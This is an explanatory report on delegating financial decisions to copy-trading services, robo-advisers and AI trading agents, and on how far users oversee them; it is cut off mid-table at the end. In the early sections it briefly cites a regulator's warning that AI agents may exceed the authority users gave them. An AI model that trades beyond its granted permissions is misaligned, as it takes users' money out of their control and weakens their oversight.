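# Delegating financial decisions to automated agents and the oversight users exercise

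## What is handed over and what oversight would require

For more than a decade, people have let software make financial decisions in their own accounts. Online platforms began by offering to copy other people's trades automatically, and investment firms began selling portfolios run by an algorithm. Since 2026, brokers and exchanges have also let customers connect AI agents that can read their accounts and place orders. In all these arrangements, the customer keeps the gains and bears the losses but does not pick the trades. How well this works depends partly on the software and partly on whether the customer reviews the trades, corrects bad ones and withdraws access when something has gone wrong.

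### Three kinds of automated delegate

An automated delegate, as the term is used here, is software that takes or carries out financial decisions in a user's account.

In copy trading, a service repeats the trades of one person, the lead trader, in the account of another, the copier. IOSCO's *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report from the international body of securities regulators, describes trades that open and close "without the copy trader necessarily being aware of each trade". The copier typically decides how much money to allocate to a lead trader and whether to copy positions that are already open or only new ones. A person usually makes the trading decisions, though some regulators told IOSCO of brokers that use an algorithm or an AI system instead of a human lead trader.

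A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire about the customer's goals, time horizon, income, other assets and tolerance for loss. An algorithm turns the answers into a portfolio, often one made of exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share). The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on these services notes that some customers have little or no contact with a person. Many robo-advisers hold discretionary authority, which is permission to trade without asking the customer each time. Others only propose a portfolio and let the customer decide whether to accept it.

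An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as placing orders. *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from FINRA, the self-regulatory body of US brokers, describes agents as planning and acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". That is the main difference from a robo-adviser, whose maker decides in advance what it can buy. An AI agent can do whatever its tools and account permissions allow. For example, according to the US broker Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade in only one, which the customer opens for the purpose. That account is self-directed, meaning the broker carries out orders and gives no advice.

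Delegated financial decisions can cause harm at very different speeds. A robo-adviser that holds diversified funds can pick a poor mix or charge too much, and the damage builds up over years. A lead trader who borrows to bet on currencies, or an AI agent that can trade options, can do serious harm within hours.

### Why people delegate

The most direct evidence on motives comes from experiments with real but small stakes. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 550 people from the Swedish working population and 408 finance professionals. Everyone made 25 decisions about how to split 100 kronor among two or five assets, and a coin toss determined what each asset paid. The 550 members of the public were then each offered one of three delegates, assigned at random, whose decisions could replace their own. Of those offered an algorithm,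 37.9% accepted, compared with 25.9% of those offered a professional who would earn exactly what the client earned and 16.9% of those offered a professional on a flat fee.

Stated trust in investment algorithms was the strongest predictor of delegating to one, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with 170% higher odds. Across the whole sample, people who said they blamed others for their own accidents delegated more, as did people who had made poorer choices in the 25 decisions. Financial literacy and numeracy made no detectable difference. Those who delegated also asked for somewhat more risk than they thought they had taken themselves (2.84 versus 2.58 on a four-point scale).

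The preference for the algorithm may not carry over to real accounts. When Holzmeister and colleagues asked participants about their actual investments, participants favoured professionals, with an average of 3.4 out of 10 for delegating to professionals and 1.7 for delegating to algorithms. In the experiment, the researchers had told participants that the algorithm would maximise their expected profit at whatever risk level they chose, which no company can promise. The researchers also suggest that people may trust an algorithm from researchers more than one from a bank.

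A British experiment tried to isolate the wish to avoid deciding. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023) let 589 participants pay to have an earlier participant's choice replace their own. In one task, participants chose whether to win a prize if a fair coin landed heads or if it landed tails, so no expert could choose better. About half still delegated this choice, and about 60% delegated a complicated portfolio task. Raising the fee from 10 pence to £1 lowered delegation by only about 4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, even though a better decision was typically worth about 10 pence.

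Freer and colleagues attribute the coin-toss result to blame shifting, in a broad sense that includes not wanting to choose. Some of the result may have been noise. As a check, they looked at the 57% of participants who never delegated an easier task while keeping a harder one. About 30% of that group delegated the coin toss. If participants had answered at random, half would have passed this check, and a quarter of those would have delegated the coin toss. Neither observed figure is far above these rates, so it is hard to know how much of the original 50% delegation rate was deliberate.

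Still, if delegating appeals to people even partly because it relieves them of deciding, oversight conflicts with that appeal because it requires further decisions. Neither experiment could test this. The Swedish participants chose once whether to delegate, and the British participants chose once for each of three types of task, but both groups learned the results only at the end and could not correct or dismiss a delegate.

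### The principal-agent problem

Delegation creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different goals. Because the principal cannot easily tell good work from bad, the agent can cut corners or serve its own interests undetected. In economics, an "agent" may be a person, a firm or a program, so "delegate" is clearer when AI agents are also under discussion.

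The people behind automated financial software may earn commissions from its use. A platform may reward lead traders for attracting copiers, and the SEC advises investors to ask whether a robo-adviser receives payment for offering particular products or sells its own affiliates' funds. Misunderstanding is another problem with AI agents, and FINRA lists as a risk that they may go beyond the authority the user gave or meant to give.

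The Swedish sessions suggest that paying the delegate according to the client's result, a standard remedy, may not be enough. In *You can't always get what you want* (Stefan, Holmén and colleagues, 2022), the 408 professionals made better decisions than the public when deciding for themselves. When they decided for clients, their decisions were no better than the clients' own, whether they received a flat fee or shared the client's payoff. The portfolios they built for clients who had asked for different levels of risk also overlapped considerably, which Stefan and colleagues attribute to differences in how people perceive risk. A client can therefore get the wrong portfolio even from an honest delegate whose pay depends on the client's result.

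The algorithm in the same experiment removed one source of this trouble by treating each risk level identically for everyone. Level 1 gave a guaranteed payoff, and level 4 put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. But this consistency doesn't ensure that a client who typed "3" meant the same thing by it as the programmers did.

### Six points at which a user can exercise oversight

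"Oversight" covers several acts, and a user may do one of them carefully and never do another. The table shows what each act involves for each kind of delegate, though not every service offers every option.

| Point of oversight | Copy trading | Robo-adviser | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the delegate | Picking a lead trader | Picking a firm | Picking a model and the software that runs it |
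| Setting the mandate | Deciding how much money follows the trader | Answering the questionnaire | Writing instructions and granting permissions |
| Approving actions | Confirming each trade before the service copies it | Accepting a proposed portfolio or change | Confirming each order before it goes out |
| Monitoring | Reading the copied trades and open positions | Reading holdings, fees and trades | Reading orders and the agent's record of its actions |
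| Overriding | Closing a copied position by hand | Changing or rejecting an allocation | Cancelling or reversing an order |
| Revoking | Ceasing to copy | Closing or moving the account | Disconnecting the agent |

The mandate is the set of goals, limits and instructions that a user gives a delegate. Under discretionary authority, the user controls the delegate almost entirely through the mandate. Spain's securities regulator told IOSCO that it treats automatic copying as portfolio management because the client doesn't have to do anything after agreeing to the mandate. Mandates also go out of date as people lose jobs, have children or approach retirement, and the SEC warns that clients must often update a robo-adviser themselves.

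Users can stop a particular bad trade before it happens only if the trade needs their approval. Some Israeli copy-trading services offer a semi-automatic version in which the copier receives a notice of each trade and decides whether to make it. This requires the user's attention at every trade, which is much of what they hoped to save by delegating.

Monitoring means checking what the delegate has done closely enough to notice a fault, and a glance at the balance is often not enough. A user who has noticed nothing has no reason to override a decision or revoke access, so a low rate of overrides could come from users who checked and were satisfied or from users who never looked. Revoking access does not undo past trades. Selling the investments may incur tax, and the SEC suggests asking whether a robo-adviser can freeze sales when markets are volatile.

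People say they want to keep some of these powers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks an AI agent might do, including personal finance tasks. Respondents who trusted the agent more, or expected it to save them money, wanted more automation. In their written answers, many were happy for the AI to do most of a task as long as a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the survey doesn't show whether the same people would keep reading trade notifications if they received dozens a month. Where legal duties of suitability and loyalty apply, the firm is responsible for part of the oversight.

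### How often it pays to check

A simple model gives some idea of how much monitoring is reasonable to expect. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that one check costs c in time and effort. Faults arise at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each costs L per day until the user notices it. A user who checks every T days spends c/T per day on checking. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so it runs for T/2 days and costs LT/2. With λ faults per day, that adds λLT/2 to the daily bill:

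cost per day ≈ c/T + λLT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T* = √(2c/(λL))

If a check costs $5, a fault occurs every 500 days on average (λ = 1/500) and an unnoticed fault loses $20 a day, the best interval between checks is about 16 days. Checking and faults together then cost about 63 cents a day. Checking daily would cost about $5.02 a day, eight times as much. If an unnoticed fault loses $2,000 a day, the best interval falls to about 1.6 days. A hundredfold rise in the daily loss shortens the interval only tenfold because the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss.

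So checking a robo-adviser twice a month may be sensible, and infrequent checking is not in itself evidence of neglect. However, the model assumes that each check finds every fault. If a check has only a one-in-four chance of finding a fault, the average fault lasts 3.5T days instead of T/2. In the $20 case, the best interval then drops from 16 days to about 6, and the daily cost rises to about $1.67.

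The model fails when losses come fast. Suppose an account holds $10,000 and a faulty agent can lose all of it within an hour. A check helps only if it happens during that hour, when it saves half the balance on average. With one fault every 500 days, the chance that a fault began in the hour before any given check is 1 in 12,000. The average check therefore saves about 42 cents and costs $5. Checking more often only increases the net loss, so no regular checking interval is worthwhile. Robinhood warns customers that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

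A hard limit does help. This is a restriction, such as a spending cap, that the broker or platform enforces outside the delegate, so the delegate cannot exceed it whatever it decides. If the agent in the example can reach only $500, the average cost of such faults falls from $20 a day to $1, even if nobody is watching. The cap also restricts what the agent can usefully do, which is a real drawback for someone who wanted it to manage the whole $10,000.

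### Why returns reveal so little

Many users will judge a delegate by whether the account has gained value. This is a very weak test for faults whose effects build slowly, such as high fees or mediocre choices, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a delegate falls short of a fair alternative by μ per year on average, and the gap between the two varies from year to year with a standard deviation (volatility) of σ. After n years, the standard error of the average gap is σ/√n. By the usual convention a shortfall stands out from chance when it reaches two standard errors, which requires

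n = (2σ/μ)² years

For a shortfall of 2% a year and volatility of 10%, that is 100 years, and even then the measured gap would have only an even chance of clearing the threshold. Checking more often does not shorten the wait, because as long as returns are roughly independent from one day to the next, the precision of the average depends on the length of the record. Over 30 years, the same shortfall would reduce the final sum by more than 40%.

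At the same volatility, a larger shortfall of 10% a year takes only four years to detect. If a user can compare a robo-adviser with an index fund that has nearly the same holdings, the gap between their returns might vary by only 2% a year, so the 2% shortfall could also take four years to detect. Few customers will have such a benchmark, and there may not be one for a lead trader in volatile currencies.

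People rely on past returns anyway when they choose a delegate. In the British experiment, an expert's past earnings were mostly luck, and participants were told so in the instructions. When participants could see earnings, a risk rating and a rating of decision quality, about 30% of those who delegated picked the expert with the highest earnings, despite that expert's low quality rating. When Freer and colleagues hid the quality ratings, most of those who delegated chose one of the two highest earners, both of low quality. When they hid the earnings instead, very few did. Participants could use the quality ratings, but earnings distracted many of them. Australia's regulator told IOSCO of copy-trading services that show customers a leaderboard of lead traders ranked by profit and loss.

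Users can usefully check for faults that are visible at once, such as fees higher than they agreed to, holdings that break the mandate, or orders nobody asked for. For example, a cautious saver can see from a single statement that the account contains leveraged currency bets, whatever the balance is.

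## Copy trading and what followers monitor

Platforms such as eToro and ZuluTrade have offered copy trading since the late 2000s. Many publish rankings and follower counts, so outsiders can see fairly well whom people copy. They have more difficulty observing what copiers do afterwards, because public data rarely include logins, page views or changed settings.

### From the ranking page to the exit

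Copy traders usually start with a ranking of lead traders. *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024) describes two cryptocurrency services, TraderWagon and Bybit. Until March 2023, TraderWagon's front page listed up to 18 portfolios, ranked by their return over the previous 30 days, and invited visitors to "copy trades with one click". Lead traders needed no qualifications, and one person could run up to six portfolios at once.

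TraderWagon offered copiers two ways to commit their money. Under the fixed-ratio setting, the copier's account held assets in the same proportions as the leader's. If a leader deposited $100 and put $10 into one asset and $20 into another, a copier with $10,000 got $1,000 of the first and $2,000 of the second. Under the fixed-amount setting, the copier chose total and per-asset sums in advance. The service then repeated each trade as the leader made it. Copiers may still get a worse price than the leader because, as IOSCO notes, orders from a popular leader's followers can move the market.

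Some platforms let copiers attach a stop order to the leader's performance (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, *Copy Trading*, working paper, 2018). Once set, the order needs no attention, but in a fast-falling market it may sell at a lower price than the copier intended. Copiers can also stop copying at any time. The platform then closes all their copied positions at the current market price, so a copier who leaves after a fall realizes the loss.

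Lead traders typically earn money from their copiers. In 2018, eToro paid popular leaders up to 2% a year of the assets allocated to copying them, and ZuluTrade paid a commission on the volume traded in copiers' accounts. TraderWagon instead gave leaders 10% of copiers' profits, and Bybit gave them between 10% and 15%. Leaders did not share in copiers' losses.

Profit sharing of this kind makes gambling attractive to leaders. Suppose copiers have committed $10,000 to copying a leader who makes an even-odds bet that will gain or lose 20%. The leader collects $200 from the copiers if the bet wins and owes them nothing if it fails. On average, the leader gains $100 and the copiers lose $100. A bet twice as large doubles both figures.

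### An experiment on copying and risk

Apesteguia and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Heidelberg in 2017 with 176 participants from a student pool. Each participant first chose one of four lotteries, which measured their appetite for risk. They then chose one of four artificial assets, each starting at a price of 100, and decided in each of up to 40 periods whether to hold or sell. Participants knew the rules below and could simulate price paths as often as they liked. The last two columns follow from those rules.

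| Asset | Equally likely moves in each period | Chance of a crash to 50 in each period | Chance of a crash within 40 periods | Average value if held for 40 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | +5% or −4% | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| C | +5.5% or −3% | 1% | 33% | 127 |
| D | +10% or −3% | 4% | 80% | 118 |

Asset D does worse on average than B or C if held to the end and carries far more risk, so it suits only people who enjoy risk. Based on the lottery measure, 3 of the 176 participants did.

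Every participant chose an asset twice, and the second round differed between groups. Eighty repeated the task. Another 48 first saw a list of what those 80 people had chosen and earned in their first round, sorted from highest to lowest earnings and shown five at a time. The remaining 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each entry. Pressing the button gave the copier whatever the copied person had earned in the second round, which the copier could not see in advance.

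In the second round, 32.5% of the group without a list chose D, compared with 47.9% of the group with the list. In the group with the copy button, 65% either chose D or copied someone who had chosen it in the first round. People who saw the list and chose D themselves also held it about twice as long, for an average of about 21 periods instead of 11. Each period carried a 4% chance of a crash.

Seventeen of the 48 people with a copy button used it. Twelve copied the top earner and three copied someone else in the top five. Fifteen of the 17 copied a person who had held D. Participants who had been more cautious in the lottery task were more likely to copy, but this finding is uncertain because only 17 people copied.

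The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups already differed before anyone saw a list. In the first round, 15% of the group that never got a list chose D, compared with about 27% of the other two groups combined, a figure inferred from the 21.6% share among all participants. Between the rounds, D's share rose by about 18 percentage points in the group without a list and about 29 points in the other two combined. By this measure, the list and the button together may have added about 12 points, half the second-round gap. The button's own effect is also uncertain because the estimate rests on a difference between 31 and 23 people in groups of 48.

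In an Ontario Securities Commission experiment, summarised by IOSCO, participants invested virtual money in fictitious stocks. Those who could copy a "high performing" user made 18% more trades than a control group. Experimental research at Strasbourg University for the French regulator found that copy trading encouraged risk taking.

Apesteguia and colleagues concluded in 2018 that copy trading reduces welfare, judged by people's own attitudes to risk before outcomes are known. The abstract of the journal version, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020), omits the welfare claim but keeps the conclusion that copy trading leads to excessive risk taking. The group with the copy button happened to have the highest average payoff. Twelve people had copied the top earner, who had a record in asset D but switched to the moderate asset B in the second round and did well with it. The switch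 happened to benefit the copiers, but they had no way to stop copying if it had gone badly. The experiment therefore tested how people select a leader but could not test how they monitor one.

### Why rankings by past return favour risk takers

Ranking traders by recent return puts risk takers at the top even when nobody has any skill. Suppose a platform has 1,000 lead traders who each have an expected monthly return of zero. Half are cautious, with monthly returns that have a standard deviation of 5%, and half are bold, with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of the 500 cautious traders will gain about 15% in a typical month, and about 110 of the bold traders will gain more. A front page that lists the top 20 will almost certainly show only bold traders. Their expected return next month is still zero, and each has about a one-in-six chance of losing more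 than 20%.

Platform rules can make a leader's record even less informative. On TraderWagon, a leader could open one portfolio betting that bitcoin would rise and another betting that it would fall, then close the loser and show off the winner. Half of all portfolios there lasted less than three days. Kawai and colleagues traced one leader who reached the front page in February 2023 with a single successful portfolio, then closed most later portfolios at a loss, many within days. Because the ranking used percentage returns, a leader could also climb it with very little money at stake. Once a portfolio reached the front page, more than half of its leader's total profit came from copiers' payments.

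Some platforms publish risk scores beside returns, which should help careful copiers. But Apesteguia and colleagues point out that past behaviour may not reliably predict how much risk a leader will take next, and that the biggest risk takers within each risk category are still likely to lead its ranking. They suggest that copying several leaders with different investments might reduce risk more than the scores do.

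### Whom copiers choose on real platforms

Kawai and colleagues collected public data from TraderWagon between October 2022 and August 2023, and from Bybit between February and August 2023. Both services dealt in perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The average copier had between $1,000 and $2,000 invested in copying a leader at TraderWagon and about $500 at Bybit.

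The researchers measured a portfolio's popularity as its number of copiers divided by the maximum allowed. Before TraderWagon redesigned its site, popularity there correlated more strongly with the default ranking, by 30-day return (0.53 in magnitude), than with a ranking by total profit (0.20). Bybit's default ranking used the combined profit of a portfolio's copiers over seven days, and popularity there correlated more strongly with that ranking (0.65) than with 30-day return (0.25). Copiers on both platforms seemed to follow the default ranking.

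The Bybit result is the weaker of the two because the ranking sums copiers' profits, so a profitable portfolio ranks higher when more people copy it. A high rank may therefore be a result of popularity as much as a cause of it.

A regression on TraderWagon data separates the effect of appearing on the first page from that of the return itself. Before the redesign, a first-page listing was associated with a 22-percentage-point increase in the share of follower places filled at the median of popularity, and a 77-point increase at the 90th percentile. Without a first-page listing, an extra 100 percentage points of return was associated with an increase of only about 3 points at the median.

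The redesign in March 2023 moved the full ranking off the front page, and the first-page effect fell to 13 points at the median and 62 at the 90th percentile. Kawai and colleagues see this as further evidence that layout influences copiers. However, TraderWagon also changed the ranking from 30-day to 7-day return, while the regression still used 30-day return. Only 44% of the top 20 by 7-day return were also in the top 20 by 30-day return, so part of the fall may come from this mismatch.

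Older data also show that copying was concentrated on a few leaders. Apesteguia and colleagues found that in May 2018 only 2,417 of eToro's 193,701 ranked users had any copiers, and that the top 5% of those leaders accounted for 93% of all copying relationships.

### What is known about monitoring

The TraderWagon data contain some signs of copiers leaving after a portfolio dropped off the first page. At the 10th percentile of changes in popularity, where portfolios were losing copiers fastest, the change was 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points lower per half-day after the drop, or five or six people for a portfolio with room for 400 copiers. The effect was not detectable at the median. The regression controlled for changes in return, so some people may have been reacting to the ranking itself.

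Many other copiers appear to have stayed, either out of inertia or because they were content. At the 90th percentile of popularity, portfolios that had once been on the first page had 51 to 59 percentage points more of their places filled than portfolios that had never been there. The analysis concentrated on the 100 highest-ranked portfolios, so it provides little evidence about those that collapsed, where a failure to leave would have mattered most.

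Bybit promoted leaders to its "Gold" level for depositing funds and making consistent profits, and allowed Gold leaders up to 2,000 copiers. Copiers typically made money for about a week after a promotion, but then their results dropped sharply and often turned negative. In the worst quarter of cases, a portfolio's copiers were together down more than $15,000 within ten days. Some decline is expected when promotion follows a lucky run, and the loss per person may have been modest ($15,000 shared among 300 copiers is $50 each). Still, a copier who checked once a fortnight could have missed the whole reversal.

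Copied trades may also look better than they are. A 2014 study of eToro by Liu and colleagues, as summarised by Apesteguia and colleagues, found that copied trades made money more often than ordinary trades but gained less when they succeeded and lost more when they failed. A copier who checks only occasionally will mostly see small wins. A 2018 study by Pelster and Hoffmann, also on eToro data, found that leaders with copiers were more likely to sell winning positions early and hold on to losing ones. The closed trades on such an account can look healthy while losses build up in the open positions, so a useful check has to include both.

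None of this evidence measures monitoring directly. Kawai and colleagues counted copiers per portfolio and did not follow individuals, so their figures cannot show how long a person stayed, whether that person read the trades or changed a stop order, or why they left. IOSCO is concerned about investors who copy trades "without active monitoring or intervention", but it does not give a measured rate. People who carelessly pick a leader from the top of a list may still watch a falling balance closely, so how they choose does not establish whether they check the trades later. Determining that would take account-level records of when copiers looked, what they saw and what they did next.

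### When automatic copying counts as portfolio management

Spain treats automatic copying as portfolio management, in line with an EU-wide approach that dates from 2012. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, details this approach in its 2023 *Supervisory Briefing* on firms offering copy trading. The firm needs authorisation as a portfolio manager, and the client gives it a mandate by clicking an "autocopy" button. If the client must approve each trade, the service may instead be investment advice, the transmission of orders, or both.

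An option to intervene does not usually change a service's classification as portfolio management. Some services give the client a limited time to reject a trade and carry it out if the client does nothing. ESMA treats this as portfolio management because the trade does not require any action by the client. It says the same classification is likely where clients can set stop-losses, limit borrowing or close positions themselves. Approving a batch of future trades in advance does not count as approving each one.

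The briefing is not binding, and ESMA asks supervisors to judge each business model separately. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025), which answers a question about the EU's newer rules for crypto-assets, uses the same method to classify copy trading in those assets.

Firms and commentators have argued that copiers remain in control. Copiers choose the leader and the amount, can often set a stop order, and can leave at any time, and their money stays in their own accounts. On this view, the firm merely carries out the client's standing instructions. *What brokers can expect from ESMA's guidance on copy trading*, on the trade site FinanceFeeds, quotes a description of copy trading as an "execution only" service. One respondent to IOSCO's consultation doubted that copy trading has all the characteristics of discretionary portfolio management.

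This argument has some merit, since a copier can leave more easily than many investors can leave a fund, and the leader usually knows nothing about the copier's circumstances. But these powers protect only the copiers who use them, and the evidence on how many do is poor. A 2025 post on a University of Oxford law blog argues that when one account exactly and automatically mirrors another, the leader is in effect making the copier's investment decisions. It notes that leaders still generally avoid a money manager's duties because copiers' funds stay in separate accounts.

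When copy trading is classified as portfolio management, the firm must assess suitability and take on much of the monitoring that a copier might neglect. ESMA expects firms to vet lead traders, restrict what they can trade, and check that copied trades stay within each client's risk limits. If a leader switches to an unsuitable product, the firm's systems should block automatic copying of those trades. A firm that only carries out orders generally just has to check whether the client has the knowledge and experience for the product, and warn them if not. Portfolio management clients do get one fewer reminder to check their investments, because the firm must disclose costs before the service begins but need not do so again for each trade.

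IOSCO's 2025 report recommends similar practices worldwide, including procedures for removing lead traders and regular reviews of how copiers fare. Some firms already calculate a risk rating for each lead trader and disable copying when the rating exceeds a threshold. But some regulators told IOSCO of problems with how firms oversee such controls.

The protection also depends on who provides the service. According to *ESMA is mad about copy trading*, an article on the trade site TradeInformer, most brokers lack a portfolio management licence and outsource the service to a firm that has one. Many copy-trading services operate across borders, and IOSCO reports that most authorities have taken no action against them because their powers don't extend abroad.

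## Robo-advisers with full control and what clients watch

Clients of a robo-adviser with discretionary authority have very little to do once they have joined. The software restores the intended mix of investments when markets shift it, so clients have little reason to log in except to see how their investments are doing. Several brokers and fund companies have given researchers records of individual logins, which the public data on copy trading lack. But people also log in to accounts that they manage themselves, and their reasons for doing so affect what researchers can infer about oversight from a login.

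### Looking again at good news

Investors look at their accounts partly because they enjoy seeing good news. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) analysed about 97,400 self-directed accounts at the British broker Barclays Stockbroking, using daily records of whether each investor logged in from April 2012 to March 2016. The median account had a login about every 8 days and a trade about every 70.

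The researchers wanted to distinguish investors who log in to learn something from those who log in to look at something they already know. They studied cases in which an investor bought a stock and then made no other trade for several days. Over the next five days, investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the new stock had risen the day before, or 1.5 points after controlling for the size of the gain, the wider market and their other stocks. People who logged in to find out whether the stock had risen would have done so equally often after gains and losses, so the extra logins must have come from people who already had some idea of the answer.

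Investors may have heard that a share was up without knowing what their holding was now worth. Weekends and holidays provide a cleaner test because prices don't change. Among investors who had already logged in during a market closure, those whose recent purchase had risen on the last trading day were about 1 percentage point (4.9%) more likely to log in again before the market reopened.

Three online experiments support this interpretation. In one, 1,780 British investors received an email showing how their largest long-held stock had performed over six months, with an offer of £1 to answer more questions about it. About 26% of those with a loss accepted, and the share was 5 percentage points higher among those with a gain. In another, doubling the fee to £2 raised participation about three-quarters as much as a gain did. In an American version, the researchers told some participants they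 would see the exact figures only in the follow-up survey, but this made little difference. The researchers could not assign gains and losses at random, so people with winning stocks may have differed in other ways.

Barclays customers were also about 10% more likely to trade one of their other stocks when their recent purchase had gained value. This difference disappeared once Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues accounted for whether the customer had logged in. A loss on one holding apparently kept some people from logging in, and therefore from trading their other stocks.

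### The ostrich effect and its exceptions

Economists call investors' tendency to check their portfolios less after bad news the ostrich effect. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) models it by assuming that paying attention to information increases its emotional impact. Under this assumption, an investor who suspects a loss has a reason not to check, even when checking takes no money or effort.

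Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, tested the idea on US retirement accounts at the fund company Vanguard in 2007 and 2008. They focused on 100,000 investors who received no quarterly statements by post, because logins were a fuller measure of their attention. The median investor logged in 36 times in two years and traded once. Logins were 9.5% lower on the day after a fall in the Dow Jones index of large US companies, and they also fell when investors expected more volatile markets. People who held only bonds logged in more when shares were down, which fits the idea, since a falling stock market was not bad news for them.

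Extreme falls had the opposite effect, with more logins after a one-day drop of more than roughly 3% than after a day with no change. Many investors also logged in during the crash of late 2008, although they knew from the headlines what to expect. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that some were considering whether to rebalance their portfolios and others were merely curious. They also mention a smaller study with mixed results, so the effect may not hold for every group of investors.

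Looking less may have helped some of these investors. The share of logged-in accounts that traded was about 13% higher after a day when the market fell, but fewer people logged in, and the total number of trades did not detectably change. Investors with a strong ostrich effect tended to trade less in falling markets, which would have protected anyone inclined to sell in a panic. It is unclear how many mistakes they avoided, because the records include when people traded but not what they bought or sold.

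### Why logins are a poor measure of oversight

In the ostrich effect, people check an account somewhat less often when it is losing money, which is when a fault may be doing damage. But the resulting delay is small. For someone who usually logs in every 16 days, 9.5% fewer logins would lengthen the average gap to just under 18 days.

More importantly, a login shows very little about what the person checked. Sicherman and colleagues compare much of this activity to "shaking the piggy bank", and such checks would rarely expose a high fee or an unsuitable portfolio. A client can also oversee an account carefully without logging in, for example by reading a statement sent by post. Time spent on the website is a somewhat better measure than the number of logins, but it still doesn't show what the client understood.

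### What changed after clients joined

Three field studies followed clients of robo-advisers. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) examined more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard before joining its Personal Advisor Service. A human adviser explained the plan to each client. Once the client accepted, an algorithm traded automatically and reviewed the portfolio every quarter. An earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), gives more detail on logins and on clients quitting the service.

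*Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 11,145 clients of a German online bank. The bank's tool left more to the client, who chose between index funds and actively managed funds and could change the proposed list, so it falls between a managed portfolio and advice that the client is free to refuse.

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a large US service that combined an algorithm with human advisers. Two of the researchers worked at Vanguard, and the average balance matches the one in the 2020 draft, so the clients probably overlap heavily with those of Rossi and Utkus. The two US studies should therefore not count as independent evidence.

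| | Rossi and Utkus | Loos and colleagues | Greig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Joined in 2015–2017 | Joined in 2014–2017 | Enrolled in 2014–2018 |
| Main comparison | The same people before joining | The 4,488 existing bank clients before joining | Clients of human advisers with high and low retention |
| Attention | About six hours a year less on managing investments | Logins up from 26.6 to 45.9 a month | 14% less time on the website with a high-retention adviser |
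| Trading | Software took over | Trades up from 1.7 to 3.7 a month | Software traded for both groups |
| Diversification | Index funds up from 46% to 81% of holdings, international funds from 11% to 31% | Index funds up by 20.6 percentage points, less concentration | No meaningful difference between groups |
| Returns | Slightly lower expected returns, 15.8% less risk | No estimate | No meaningful difference between groups |
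| Quitting | Under 5% a year in the 2020 draft | No estimate | 9.4% within three years with a high-retention adviser, 13.2% with a low-retention one |

The Vanguard portfolios improved mainly because they became less risky. Their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, rose by 16.1%. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because people chose when to join. Still, the changes in holdings followed mechanically from the algorithm, and so many clients are unlikely to have made the same changes on their own.

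The service raised total costs for most clients by about 0.17 percentage points a year, or roughly $700 on the median portfolio of about $408,000. Average fund charges fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but the service itself cost up to 0.30%. Rossi and Utkus value the time saved at $450 a year, so for a typical client the service was worth its price only if better diversification or financial planning made up the difference.

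### How attention faded

New Vanguard clients paid more attention to their accounts at first, then less than they had before joining. The 2020 draft by Rossi and Utkus compared each client's attention with the same person's attention before joining. In the month when the service took over, clients logged in on about five more days than before and spent about 90 more minutes on the website. The increase in time spent disappeared within two months, and clients later spent about 30 fewer minutes a month on the website than before joining. By the third year, they were logging in on about 1.5 fewer days a month than before joining. People without the service logged in on an average of 4.3 days a month.

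Logins through the mobile app stayed above their earlier level, however. The app gave clients a quick view of their finances but was not suited to detailed research. Rossi and Utkus conclude that clients studied the service at the beginning and, as their trust grew, mostly glanced at the value of their portfolios. This is plausible, but some of the time clients saved must previously have gone to researching and placing trades, which the software now handled. Their total time could therefore have fallen even if they spent as long as before checking on the algorithm.

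The German clients appear to have become more active after joining, logging in 73% more often and making about twice as many trades. But these figures compare simple averages from before and after joining, and clients' portfolios also grew by 75%. Some logins may have been for everyday payments, which many people made through the bank, and even clients with no investment account logged in on 4.3 days a month. In a regression that left out the first two months, purchases rose as a share of the portfolio, while sales did not detectably change. The tool's regular savings plans may explain some of those purchases. These figures are not evidence that clients were rushing to undo the tool's choices.

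Loos and colleagues also compared clients who joined after seeing the bank's advertisements, which were sent at randomly chosen times, with those who joined unprompted. Holdings changed at least as much among those who joined after an advertisement. This makes it less likely that clients had simply changed their attitude to investing and then joined. The campaign analysis did not cover logins, so it does not establish that the tool caused the extra logins.

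Clients' overrides are harder to study than their logins. Vanguard clients could ask their adviser to change the portfolio, but Rossi and Utkus had no record of these requests and had only anecdotal evidence that they were uncommon.

### Who left after losses

Greig and colleagues measured quitting directly, relying on the firm's practice of assigning new clients to human advisers by availability. For each client, they calculated the share of the adviser's other clients who had stayed with the service, then split advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. The two groups' clients were similar when they joined and received similar portfolios, so a difference in quitting probably came from the advisers.

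Clients with a high-retention adviser were about 25% less likely to quit at any given time. The gap widened after losses:

| Client's returns | Monthly quitting, high-retention adviser | Monthly quitting, low-retention adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on average since joining | 0.33% | 0.44% |
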